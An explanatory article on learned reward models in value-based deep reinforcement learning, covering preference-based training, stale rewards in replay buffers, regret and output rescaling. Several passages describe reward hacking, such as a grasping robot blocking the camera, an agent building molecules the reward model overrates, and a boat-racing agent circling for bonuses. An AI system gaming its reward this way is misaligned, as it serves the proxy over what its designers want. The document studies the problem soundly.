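# Learned reward functions in value-based deep reinforcement learning and how they are checked against the true reward

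## Rewards, value functions and reward models

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that follows each action. Most research environments compute this number, but *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) points out that in many real applications the reward is missing or hard to specify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg, where nobody knows how to write a function that computes from the robot's sensor readings how well the scrambling is going. In such cases, researchers can train a neural network, called a reward model, on human comparisons, demonstrations or other data. Its output, the learned reward, replaces the missing number. The agent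 then maximises the learned reward, while the designer wants the true reward maximised. The two rewards can differ, and much of the research on reward models concerns how much they differ and how to find out.

At each step, the agent receives the state of its environment and chooses an action, then receives a reward and the new state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. *Decoupled Learning of Environment Characteristics for Safe Exploration* (Van Molle, Verbelen and colleagues, 2017) uses a grid of 11 by 11 squares. The agent earns +1 for picking up an item of the right colour and −1 for crashing into an obstacle, which ends the episode; otherwise the episode ends after at most 50 steps. If the agent makes two empty moves, picks up an item of the right colour on the third and crashes on the fourth, its rewards are 0, 0, +1 and −1. The return is the sum of these rewards,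 each multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0.81 − 0.729 = 0.081. Without discounting, it would be zero.

### The Q-function and Q-learning

The next reward alone is a poor guide to action, because a move that pays nothing now may lead to an item two squares away. The Q-function takes account of this. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. An agent that knew the Q-function of the best policy could act perfectly by picking, in every state, the action with the highest value. Q-learning approaches that function by repeating one small correction after each step:

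Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′, and α is the learning rate. The expression r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the temporal-difference target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Suppose the agent in the grid moves onto an empty square, so r = 0. Its current estimate for that move is 0.5, and the best action from the new square has an estimated value of 0.9. With γ = 0.9 the target is 0.81, and with α = 0.1 the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.531. If the move ends the episode, there is no next state, so the target is just the reward, which is −1 for a crash.

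The reward appears in this update only as the term r, so replacing the environment's reward with a learned one changes only that term. Repeated updates then carry the change back into the values of states many steps earlier.

Taking the maximum over next actions can overestimate value. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) starts from the known fact that the maximum of several noisy estimates is, on average, at least as high as the true maximum. If two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate has an independent error of +1 or −1 with equal chance, the larger estimate is +1 in three cases out of four. The maximum therefore averages 0.5, although the true maximum is 0. The update then passes this overestimate on to earlier states.

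A table of Q-values is enough for a toy problem. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced the table with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that computes a value for every possible action from the pixels on the screen, and applied it to seven Atari games. DQN stores past transitions (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. Mnih and colleagues drew 32 at a time from the most recent million frames. Each transition can be used in many updates, and random sampling breaks the strong correlation between consecutive frames. Old transitions remain usable because the target refers to the best next action, regardless of what the agent did at the time. A later version of DQN also computes the target with a second copy of the network, which it refreshes only after a set number of steps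 so that the target does not shift with each update. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) reports that the buffer and the second copy dramatically improve performance, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent introduction, still presents the target in this form.

DQN takes a maximum over actions, so it needs a short list of them. The Atari games had between 4 and 18 actions, but a robot arm has a continuum of joint movements. TD3 (Fujimoto and colleagues) therefore trains a second network, the actor, to output actions with a high Q-value. It also learns two Q-functions and uses the smaller of their estimates in the target to reduce the upward bias. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes SAC, whose actor chooses partly at random and earns a bonus for doing so. DQN, TD3 and SAC are all value-based in the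 sense that they learn a Q-function from a replay buffer by moving it towards the reward plus a discounted next value.

PPO (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*) instead adjusts the policy directly. It runs the current policy, raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, limits how far each round of updates can move those probabilities, and then collects fresh data. It does learn a value for each state, but only to estimate whether an action did better than expected. It has no replay buffer and takes no maximum over next actions. Errors in a learned reward therefore affect a PPO agent's behaviour differently, and an experiment with PPO is only indirect evidence about DQN, SAC or TD3. The same is true of the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, whose agents used A2C and TRPO, two relatives of PPO. They preferred such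 methods because their reward model kept changing during training. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) later made SAC work with a changing reward model by recomputing the rewards of all stored experience after each change.

### Four kinds of training data

The most direct way to train a reward model is regression. The network learns to reproduce the rewards supplied for a set of transitions, usually by minimising the squared difference between its output and the supplied value. The learned reward therefore has the same zero point and units as the data. If a simulator can supply the rewards, the agent could use them directly, so outside of experiments they have to come from people. This is a difficulty because, as Lee and colleagues note, people find it hard to rate an agent's behaviour reliably with a number.

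People find it easier to compare things than to rate them. In the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues, contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked which they preferred, that the two were equally good, or that they could not tell. They took three to five seconds per answer on average, and a whole task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses the same basic recipe, but a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, compares or ranks scenes from a simulated robot arm's attempts. The resulting reward model provides the rewards for a SAC agent.

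A third kind of data is labels for success and failure. A success classifier learns from examples of finished and unfinished tasks and outputs the probability that the task is complete. This is attractive because the designer only has to recognise the end result. Yu and colleagues stress that a reward given only at the goal leaves the agent almost nothing to learn from on the way there. A classifier's probability can rise before the task is done, which may help, but the labels don't specify how fast it should rise.

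The last approach needs demonstrations by an expert. A discriminator is a classifier that learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and D is the probability it assigns to "expert". Training the discriminator lowers −log D on expert data and −log(1 − D) on agent data. The agent receives a reward that grows with D, and the two networks train in alternation. If the agent matches the expert exactly and both supply equal amounts of data, the best discriminator outputs one half everywhere. D therefore compares the expert with the current agent, so the same state can score high early in training and middling later. In one variant that Yu and colleagues describe, the discriminator has the form D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π), where π is the probability the agent's policy gives to the action. Rearranging gives f = log D − log(1 − D) + log π, which recovers a score from the discriminator with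 the policy's own probability removed.

Researchers also mix these sources. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained a DQN-type agent on a reward model learned from comparisons. In some runs they also paired clips of human play with clips of the agent's early play, when it had only learned to imitate the human demonstrations, and automatically labelled the human clip as better.

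### The Bradley-Terry model

A comparison says which clip is better but assigns no reward to any step. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, makes the connection. It gives every item a positive strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. For clips, the strength is the exponential of the summed rewards. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums over the two clips,

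P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

Suppose the reward model's outputs add up to 2 on the first clip and 1 on the second. The clips' strengths are then e² ≈ 7.39 and e ≈ 2.72, and the predicted probability that the first clip is preferred is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73. Christiano and colleagues note that chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

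Training adjusts the network so that the choices people made become more probable. If the annotator preferred the first clip, the loss is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31, and if the annotator preferred the second, it is −log 0.27 ≈ 1.31. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap R₁ − R₂ is −0.27 in the first case and +0.73 in the second, so the less expected answer has a stronger effect on the network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this procedure logistic regression on reward differences. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 percent chance that the annotator answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is far better.

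The predicted preference depends only on the gap between the clips' summed rewards, so the zero point of the reward is left undetermined. If both clips last 25 steps, the length Ibarz and colleagues used, adding 10 to the reward of every step changes the sums from 2 and 1 to 252 and 251. The gap is still 1 and the probability is still 0.73. No number of comparisons between equally long clips can reveal that constant. (Clips of 25 and 20 steps would, because the gap between them would shift by 50.) In a task that never ends, the constant does no harm, since it adds the same amount, 10 / (1 − γ), to the return of every policy. When episodes can end early, an extra 10 per step rewards the agent for making them last longer.

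Comparisons can in principle determine the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward widens the gap between the two clips from 1 to 2 and raises the probability of choosing the better one from 0.73 to 0.88. But that scale depends on how consistent the annotator is. For the same task, someone who picks the better clip 88 percent of the time produces a gap twice as large as someone who picks it 73 percent of the time. Many experiments replace the person with a script that always prefers the clip with the higher game score. Once the reward model ranks such clips correctly, increasing the scale of its rewards always improves the fit slightly, so only the regularisation and the length of training limit the scale.

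Ibarz and colleagues call the scale of the learned reward arbitrary and rescale the reward every 100,000 steps to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. They found this standard deviation by trial because deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the scale of the reward. For SAC, the scale also changes which policy is best. Haarnoja and colleagues explain that the agent trades off reward against a bonus for randomness, so a larger reward makes the agent less random unless the weight of the bonus changes too. Rescaling is an example of an output transformation, a function that engineers place between the reward model and the agent.

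More data does not remove this kind of ambiguity. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which rewards remain possible after infinitely many demonstrations or comparisons, and there are often several. They also explain that this ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use, such as a policy that is optimal under the true reward.

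### Three meanings of "true reward"

To check a learned reward, researchers need something to hold it against, and they give the name "true reward" to three different things.

In games, the true reward is the score. Ibarz and colleagues put "true" in quotation marks when describing the Atari score this way, with good reason, since the score and the training reward differ even in experiments without a reward model. Mnih and colleagues trained DQN on rewards clipped to +1, 0 or −1, so the agent could not tell a large gain from a small one, but they reported the full score.

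In simulated robotics, the true reward is a formula. The standard walker task, for example, rewards staying upright and moving forward and penalises effort. The formula takes little compute to evaluate at every step, so one team can run many tests without human input. But a researcher wrote it as a proxy for walking well. Lee and colleagues report more desirable behaviour from an agent that learned from human feedback than from one that maximised a hand-written reward. That result could have counted as a failure if the agents had been checked against the hand-written formula.

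The third meaning is what a person wants, which has no numerical value to compare against. When Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of feedback, people could evaluate the result only by watching it. These meanings can conflict. In a well-known boat-racing game, an agent scored well by circling in one spot and collecting bonus items, but it never followed the course as people wanted. Agreement with a score or a formula shows that a reward model can recover that kind of target, but not whether it can recover what a person wants.

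### Regret and reward hacking

Write J(π) for the expected true return of a policy π. Regret is the true return lost by relying on the learned reward:

regret = J(best policy) − J(policy trained on the learned reward)

A cleaning robot from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, makes the definition concrete. A house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. Suppose the learned reward pays 1 for the attic and nothing for the rest. A robot that cleans only the attic collects everything the learned reward offers, but its true return is 1 where 3 was possible, a regret of 2. A robot that cleans the whole house collects exactly the same learned reward and has no regret at all. Regret therefore depends on the learner and the environment as well as on the reward model, and a poor learner can have high regret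 even with a perfect reward. (The word has a second use in this field: some models of human preference assume that people favour the clip with the smaller departure from optimal play, and call that departure regret.)

Reward hacking is narrower than high regret. The agent raises the learned reward through behaviour that leaves the true reward unchanged or lowers it. In one case that Skalse, Howe and colleagues cite, a robot meant to grasp an object placed itself between the object and the camera, and the reward model wrongly rewarded this. An agent that learns nothing from a noisy reward model also has high regret, but this is not reward hacking because its learned reward stays low.

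The same paper formally defines two rewards as hackable if some possible change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. The attic-only reward is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, while the true reward ranks them the other way round. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot can only clean a room or leave it. It becomes hackable if the robot may also act at random, because cleaning the bedroom one day in ten then earns more of this reward than cleaning the kitchen every day, but only a tenth as much true reward. The paper proves more generally that if policies may be random, two rewards are unhackable over the set of all policies only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same expected return.

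By that standard almost every learned reward is hackable, which makes the definition too strict to separate usable reward models from dangerous ones. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking as when a policy optimised for the stand-in reward earns less true reward than a base policy chosen in advance. In its driving example, the base policy is typical human driving, so a car trained on a flawed reward counts as hacking if it earns less true reward than a typical human driver.

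## How a learned reward is used inside Q-learning

A learned reward changes only the reward term of the Q-learning update, but it causes problems that a game score does not. The reward model may change while the replay buffer still holds rewards from an earlier version, and the model may overrate some behaviour that the agent then finds.

### The training loop

Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026), in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*, trained a DQN agent on a learned reward to run the traffic lights at a simulated junction. They wanted it to cut carbon emissions while letting nearly as many vehicles through. The labels came from a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, which read text descriptions of two stretches of traffic and chose the better one. Their system works as follows:

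1. The agent observes the traffic in each lane and chooses which of four sets of lights to turn green. A DQN agent normally takes the action with the highest Q-value and occasionally a random one.
2. The simulator runs for five seconds and returns the new state. The program stores the transition in the replay buffer.
3. The reward model computes a reward r̂(s, a) for the transition.
4. The learner draws a random batch from the buffer and forms the target r̂(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′) for each transition in it.
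5. A gradient step moves each Q(s, a) towards its target.
6. Every 5,000 steps, the program picks 1,024 pairs of traffic segments from the buffer and the language model labels them.
7. The reward model trains on the labels with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the agent carries on with the new version.

The reward model needs some data before the agent can learn from it, so Zhao and colleagues first ran the agent on an arbitrary reward and labelled pairs from that run. After that, the Q-function determines which transitions enter the buffer, the buffer determines which pairs the labeller sees, and the labels determine the next reward the Q-function learns from.

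Each run used about 20,000 labels, which cost 10 to 20 cents. The language model returned no preference on 44 percent of the pairs, which the program discarded. For the first 20,000 steps the agent learned more slowly than agents with fixed rewards, possibly because its reward kept changing. After 40,000 steps it did better than agents trained on throughput alone or emissions alone. It came close to an agent trained on the best of nine hand-tuned mixtures of the two. Their throughput was similar, but the agent with the learned reward produced emissions of about 65 grams per second, compared with 60 for the hand-tuned one.

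Some systems never retrain the reward model. Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2016), in *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator*, taught an agent to keep to one lane in a racing game. A person labelled about 30,000 frames, roughly an hour of driving, with +1 if the car was in the right lane and −1 if it was not. A network trained on these labels then supplied all the rewards for 3.5 million frames of Q-learning. It was right on 97 percent of held-out frames. A second network, trained on only a fifth of the labels, was right on 66 percent, and the agent that learned from it scored lower. The researchers had no access to the game's internal state, so they used the better network to score the driving. The experiment therefore shows that a poor reward model hurts the agent, but it cannot reveal any fault in the better one.

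### Stale rewards

A learned reward stored in the replay buffer can go out of date, unlike a game score, because the reward model changes during training. Suppose the model gives a transition a reward of 1 and the program stores that number. After the next round of labels, the new model gives the same transition 0. Whenever the learner draws the old record, its target is 1 + γ max Q(s′, a′), when it should be 0 + γ max Q(s′, a′). The target is 1 too high, and Q(s, a) moves towards it. Training on squared error settles on the average target, so the estimate ends up 1 too high if every record of the transition carries the old reward, and 0.5 too high if half of them do.

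The error then spreads backwards through bootstrapping, the practice of building one estimate on another. The target for the previous step includes the inflated value multiplied by γ, so an error of 1 shrinks to γᵏ at k steps back, as long as the best-looking action at each step leads towards the overvalued transition. With γ = 0.99, the error is still 0.61 fifty steps back and 0.37 a hundred steps back. With γ = 0.9, the value Hilleli and El-Yaniv used, it is 0.35 ten steps back and 0.005 fifty steps back. Errors on successive transitions add up to at most the largest single error divided by 1 − γ.

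A program can avoid stale rewards by computing the reward from the latest model each time it draws a transition, or by storing rewards in the buffer and overwriting them all whenever the reward model changes, which researchers call relabelling. Both methods put the same numbers into the targets, but they require different amounts of computation. Suppose the reward model changes every 20,000 steps, the buffer holds a million transitions, and the learner makes one update per step. With batches of 1,024 transitions, computing rewards at sampling time takes about 20 million evaluations between model changes, against one million for relabelling. With batches of 32, as in the original DQN, it takes only 640,000, which is fewer than relabelling needs.

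Neither method corrects the Q-function immediately. After relabelling, the old transition has the corrected reward, but the states before it still have inflated values. The correction has to propagate back through those states, as the error did, typically one step at a time. If the reward model changes again before the correction has fully propagated, the Q-function reflects a mixture of old and new rewards even though the buffer is up to date.

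### Learners without a replay buffer

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues largely avoided training on outdated rewards because their learners, A2C and TRPO, are on-policy, meaning they train only on data from the current policy and then discard it. The agent acted and learned while people compared clips of its behaviour and the reward model trained on the comparisons so far. Nearly every reward the agent learned from therefore came from a recent version of the reward model. They kept the usual settings for both learners, except that they changed TRPO's bonus for random behaviour because TRPO limits how far the policy can move in each update and may explore too little when the reward shifts.

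Christiano and colleagues tested this on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, and scored the agents on the true reward. On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 labels from a script that knew the true reward did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, though their results varied more between runs. With 1,400 labels, they did slightly better. Christiano and colleagues suggest this is because the learned reward gave credit earlier, for behaviour that usually leads to a high reward later. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as the script's to equally efficient, but each human result comes from a single run.

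The Atari games were harder. With 3,300 scripted labels, the agents matched or came close to ordinary training on BeamRider and Pong but never matched it on Space Invaders or Breakout. The results show that comparisons can produce a usable reward, but they don't show that Q-learning works when the reward changes, because none of these agents was value-based.

On-policy learners also need a great deal of fresh experience because they discard it after use. This lengthens the work when a person has to label the agent's behaviour as it learns. A replay buffer would reduce the amount of fresh experience needed if the stale rewards could be dealt with. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained a DQN-type agent on a changing reward model, but they started it from human demonstrations, which are often hard to get.

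### PEBBLE

PEBBLE, which Lee and colleagues published in 2021, combines SAC with relabelling and leaves SAC's own settings as they were.

PEBBLE begins training without any labels. A new agent moves at random, and a person comparing two clips of random movement has little basis for preferring one. For the first 10,000 steps, PEBBLE therefore rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. The reward is the logarithm of the distance between the current state and its k-th nearest neighbour in the buffer, so it is high where the agent has rarely been. This produces a range of movements for the first comparisons. The transitions stay in the buffer, and the first relabelling gives them rewards for the actual task, so SAC can also learn the task from them. An on-policy learner can start from the same exploratory policy, but it cannot reuse the transitions.

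The reward model is an ensemble of three networks, each with a tanh output. For locomotion, the program collects comparisons of 50-step clips every 20,000 steps. It can choose the pairs at random, by disagreement or by entropy. Disagreement is high when the three networks predict different preferences, such as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Entropy is highest when the predicted preference is close to 0.5, which can also happen when all three networks score the clips as equally good. Lee and colleagues mostly used entropy. Disagreement and entropy both beat random choice on a four-legged walking task but made no difference on two simpler locomotion tasks.

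The main experiments covered three locomotion tasks and six robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door or pressing a button. A script labelled the clips by comparing them according to the true reward, which the agent never saw. The locomotion agents received 400, 700 or 1,400 labels. With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE reached the same true return as SAC trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues also rebuilt the 2017 method with PPO, but even with 2,100 labels it did not match PPO trained on the true reward. The robot-arm tasks needed many more labels, from 2,500 for the easier ones to 50,000 for the hardest, and PEBBLE matched SAC's success rate on all six. All results are averages over ten runs.

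To measure relabelling's contribution, they trained agents with and without it on the four-legged walking task, using 1,400 labels. Relabelling improved the true return substantially, and adding the exploratory phase improved it further. This is direct evidence that stale rewards harm a value-based learner, although it comes from one task.

The comparison with PPO is harder to interpret because PEBBLE also had the exploratory phase and chose pairs differently. In *B-Pref*, a benchmark from largely the same team, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) gave both methods the same exploratory phase and disagreement-based queries. PEBBLE still did better in most environments, with the largest gap on the robot-arm tasks. Better queries therefore do not fully explain its advantage, but the experiment does not separate the effect of relabelling from the other differences between SAC and PPO.

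The benchmark also tested scripts that make mistakes. One gave the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, and another chose at random with probabilities from the Bradley-Terry model. Both PEBBLE and the PPO method often did poorly with such labels. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) reports a similar pattern on the two-legged walking task. At one label budget, PEBBLE earned 0.85 of what an agent with the true reward earned when the labels were perfect, and 0.76 when some were wrong. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.2 in both cases, so this drop could be chance. Relabelling keeps the buffer consistent with the latest reward model but does not correct that model's errors.

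Lee and colleagues also labelled clips themselves. Fifty comparisons were enough to teach a one-legged robot to do a backflip. In another test, an agent trained on the standard hand-written reward earned the maximum score by walking on one of its two legs. An agent trained with 200 human comparisons walked on both.

### Why the maximum favours overestimated rewards

Even a perfectly relabelled buffer contains the current reward model's errors. These errors do not cancel out, because the maximum tends to select actions with overestimated rewards, just as it tends to select actions whose noisy Q-values are too high. The effect grows with the number of actions. If n actions are equally good, and the reward model's error on each is independently +1 or −1 with equal chance, the chosen action's error is +1 unless all n errors are −1, so it averages 1 − 2/2ⁿ. This rises from 0.5 for two actions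 to 0.875 for four and almost 1 for the 18 actions of the largest Atari games. SAC and TD3 take no explicit maximum, but their actors learn to choose actions with high Q-values, which has much the same effect.

The target contains the same maximum, so a learned reward that is too high attracts the agent from many steps away. One that is too low does less harm to the value estimates if a good alternative exists, because the maximum uses the alternative's value, but the agent may then miss the best behaviour.

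Double Q-learning reduces a related bias. It uses one network to choose the next action and a second to value it:

r + γ Q₂(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q₁(s′, a)

If the first network overestimates an action's value by chance, the second may not, so the overestimate is less likely to enter the target. TD3 uses the smaller of two estimates for a similar reason. Both methods rely on the two Q-functions making different errors, but the Q-functions train on the same learned reward r̂ and so share any error in it. If the reward model gives 1 to a worthless transition, both Q-functions learn that it is worth 1, and neither method corrects this.

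More experience does not correct an overestimate that comes from a fixed reward model. In ordinary Q-learning, an agent that overrates an action will try it, receive a lower reward than expected and lower its estimate. With a fixed reward model, the agent tries the action and receives the same inflated reward again. Only a new label on the behaviour that the agent has recently discovered can correct the error.

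Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all the labels at the start of training. In Pong, some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and they repeated the same rally endlessly. The early clips had taught the reward model only part of the true reward. These agents used A2C, so the failure does not depend on a maximum over Q-values. Any learner that favours actions with higher estimated returns can move towards such errors.

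This also affects how researchers should read graphs that compare the learned and true rewards. Lee and colleagues plotted PEBBLE's learned reward beside the true reward in their benchmark and found them reasonably well aligned. They used episodes from the trained agent, and many of the comparisons used to train the reward came from similar behaviour. The agreement is encouraging for that agent, but it is weak evidence that the rewards would agree in states another agent might reach.

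### A network in place of a costly calculation

In some problems the true reward is known but takes too long to compute at every step. A chemist may need a quantum-mechanical calculation to score a molecule. *Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced ACRL, which uses a neural network to predict the reward and runs the calculation only on selected states. Eberhard, Metni and colleagues (2024) describe the full experiments in a journal article with the same title. All the experiments use variants of double deep Q-learning, so they show how a value-based learner behaves when its reward is wrong, and the researchers can compute the true reward for comparison.

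The program first calculates the true values of an initial set of states and trains the network on them by regression. The agent then learns from the network's rewards. At intervals, the program selects some of the states the agent has visited, calculates their true values, adds them to the data and retrains the network. In the first molecular task, the program did this every 500 episodes, training three networks and picking the 400 new molecules on which their predictions differed most.

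The article covers three kinds of task. In the first, the agent builds a molecule in 40 steps to maximise one of two standard scores, which are quick to compute and so allow a direct comparison with the true reward. In the second, it has five steps to improve the electronic properties of a given molecule, and each true evaluation takes about a minute. In the third, it has 30 steps to reduce drag on a wing by adjusting how air is blown out of or sucked into the wing's surface, and each evaluation is a fluid simulation that takes two to three minutes.

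Eberhard and colleagues report speed-ups of 50, 6.25 and 3,000 times. Each is the number of rewards the agent used divided by the number of true evaluations, so it leaves out the time to train the reward model. The table adds their estimate of 12 hours for that training. The hours for the true reward are also estimates, since 450,000 hours is about 51 years.

| Task | True evaluations | Learned rewards used | Ratio | Hours if every reward were true | Hours with ACRL |
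|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building molecules | 4,000 | 200,000 | 50 | 56 | 13 |
| Improving molecules | 4,000 | 25,000 | 6.25 | 416 | 78 |
| Reducing drag | 3,000 | 9,000,000 | 3,000 | 450,000 | 165 |

By this count, the savings are factors of about 4, 5 and 2,700. The method helps most when each evaluation is slow and the agent needs many of them.

The learned reward also led to good behaviour, as long as the true evaluations continued. When building molecules, the ACRL agent did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. A third agent used a reward model that was fixed after its initial training on about 134,000 small molecules. As this agent learned, it built larger molecules than any in that data. On one score, which measures how drug-like a molecule is, it found molecules that the reward model mistakenly rated highly. Retraining on a few thousand selected molecules prevented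 this reward hacking.

In the second task, the fixed reward model did as well as the updated one. The agent was allowed only five changes, so it could not get far from the molecules in the original data. Both reward models agreed closely with the true values on randomly selected molecules. Training an agent on the true reward would have taken too many resources, so there is no direct measure of regret.

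In the wing task, the form of the reward can limit the damage from prediction errors. Each step's reward is the predicted drag before the change minus the predicted drag after it. If the predictions over an episode are 10, 9 and 7, the rewards are 1 and 2, for a total of 3. If the network wrongly predicts 4 for the middle state, the rewards become 6 and −3, and the total is still 3. Without discounting, only errors at the first and last states affect the total. But the agent chooses where to finish, so it still gains by ending in a state whose drag the network underestimates. Eberhard and colleagues think this probably happened early in training. Both predicted and true drag then fell sharply with each retraining, and the final designs had much lower drag than those found with a fixed reward model.

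ACRL's published algorithm stores learned rewards in the replay buffer and does not relabel them, so it trains on some stale rewards. This may matter less than it does for PEBBLE, because ACRL's network predicts a physical quantity in fixed units, and successive versions should approach the same values. A reward model trained on comparisons, such as PEBBLE's, has no fixed zero point and its scale can drift, so its rewards may change even for behaviour it already ranks correctly. The stale rewards in ACRL's buffer are least accurate where the old network made its largest errors, including in states the agent had been exploiting.

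## Sigmoid, tanh and other rescalings of the reward model's output

Transformations of the reward model's output range from dividing by a constant to applying a threshold. Some only make the best policy easier to learn, but others, including the sigmoid and tanh, can change which policy is best.

### Why the raw scale causes trouble

In a table of Q-values, the scale of the reward hardly matters. If every reward is ten times larger, every Q-value becomes ten times larger and the best action in each state stays the same. A neural network is more sensitive, because its training error has the same units as the reward. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) worked out that updates to the last layer grow in proportion to the targets. Updates to the earlier layers depend on the error multiplied by the last layer's weights, and both of these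 grow with the targets, so doubling the rewards quadruples those updates.

They also measured the effect in 57 Atari games, using a DQN agent with double Q-learning. For each game they took the median size of the gradient, which determines the size of the update. When the agent trained on the full game score, these medians spanned more than six orders of magnitude, even after leaving out the most extreme 5 percent of games. No single learning rate suits updates that vary this much. A reward learned from comparisons has no fixed units, unlike a game score, so its scale is largely arbitrary.

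Changing the reward scale has a different effect from changing the learning rate. Suppose the network estimates a value of 3 and the target is 5. Halving the learning rate halves the step upwards. Halving the rewards and next-state values lowers the target to 2.5, so the network moves down instead. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *ANS*, multiplied the rewards of simulated robots by various constants and trained A2C and DDPG, a value-based predecessor of TD3. The right constant could turn an agent that learned nothing into a well-trained one, although the effect was much larger for A2C than for DDPG. Rewards that were too small did harm. With a multiplier of 0.5, more units in A2C's network tended to get stuck at an output of zero. Wu and colleagues suggest multipliers of 5 or 10, but they used hand-written rewards, so those numbers mean little for a reward model with arbitrary units.

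Retraining the reward model makes this problem worse, because the scale of the rewards can change while the agent is learning. Suppose two actions are equally good and both have a Q-value of 10. A new version of the reward model ranks everything as before but gives rewards twice as large, so both values should rise to 20. If the first action appears more often in the training batches, its value may reach 15 while the other is still at 12. For a while, the agent will choose the first action only because the reward scale has changed. Relabelling the replay buffer with the new rewards does not prevent this, because the Q-function still needs many updates to fit them.

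### Standardising and clipping

Standardisation removes the arbitrary units. If the raw outputs have mean m and standard deviation d, the agent receives

r′ = (r − m) / d

If the reward model's outputs have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns a raw output of 6 into 1 and a raw output of 0 into −2. The program can then multiply the result by whatever standard deviation suits the learner. Ibarz and colleagues chose 0.05 for Atari. Dividing by a positive constant never changes which of two returns is larger, but subtracting the mean from each reward can if the episodes differ in length.

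This holds only while m and d stay fixed. If the program estimates them from the agent's recent behaviour, the mean rises as the agent improves, and the same behaviour gets a lower reward than before. Once the agent behaves in much the same way each time, its rewards hardly vary, so d becomes small and dividing by it magnifies the remaining differences, including noise. Each new estimate also makes the rewards stored in the replay buffer out of date, even if the reward model has not changed.

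Standardisation does not shrink an outlier relative to the other rewards. For example, if a reward model gives 50 outputs of −1, 50 of +1 and one mistaken output of 100, the mean is about 1 and the standard deviation about 10. After standardisation, the mistaken output is almost 10, while the gap between a good and a bad ordinary step has shrunk from 2 to 0.2.

Clipping limits large rewards, usually by replacing anything above 1 with 1 and anything below −1 with −1. Most Atari games give rewards of at least one point, so the DQN agents that Mnih and colleagues trained this way maximised how often they scored, regardless of how much. *Preserving Outputs Precisely while Adaptively Rescaling Targets* (van Hasselt and Hessel, 2018) gives the example of Ms. Pac-Man, in which a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost between 200 and 1,600. An agent trained with clipped rewards collects pellets and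 does not chase ghosts.

The changed objective can also help by accident. In Time Pilot, van Hasselt and colleagues found that an agent with unclipped rewards quickly shot down the mothership, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The agent with clipped rewards ignored the mothership, shot at anything that moved and ended up with more points. Both agents used a discount factor of 0.99, which limited their planning to about a dozen seconds ahead. The unclipped agent therefore took the large reward without accounting for the harder level that followed.

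The effect of clipping a learned reward depends on its raw scale. Clipping at 1 does nothing when all outputs lie between −0.1 and 0.1, but when most lie above 1, it gives all of those the same value. Standardising the outputs before clipping therefore makes sense.

### The signed logarithm

A logarithm compresses large rewards without making them equal. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, introduced DQfD, a DQN agent that first trains on recordings of human play. They noticed that people often beat DQN in games where clipping hid important differences. In Private Eye, some actions earn 25,000 points and others earn 10, and clipping turns both into 1. DQfD instead receives

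r′ = sign(r) · log(1 + |r|)

The sign keeps penalties negative, and adding 1 keeps a reward of zero at zero. With the natural logarithm, 25,000 becomes 10.1 and 10 becomes 2.4. The agent can now tell which is better, but the larger reward is worth only about four times as much as the smaller one, instead of 2,500 times. Five rewards of 10 points now total 12.0, which is more than a single reward of 25,000.

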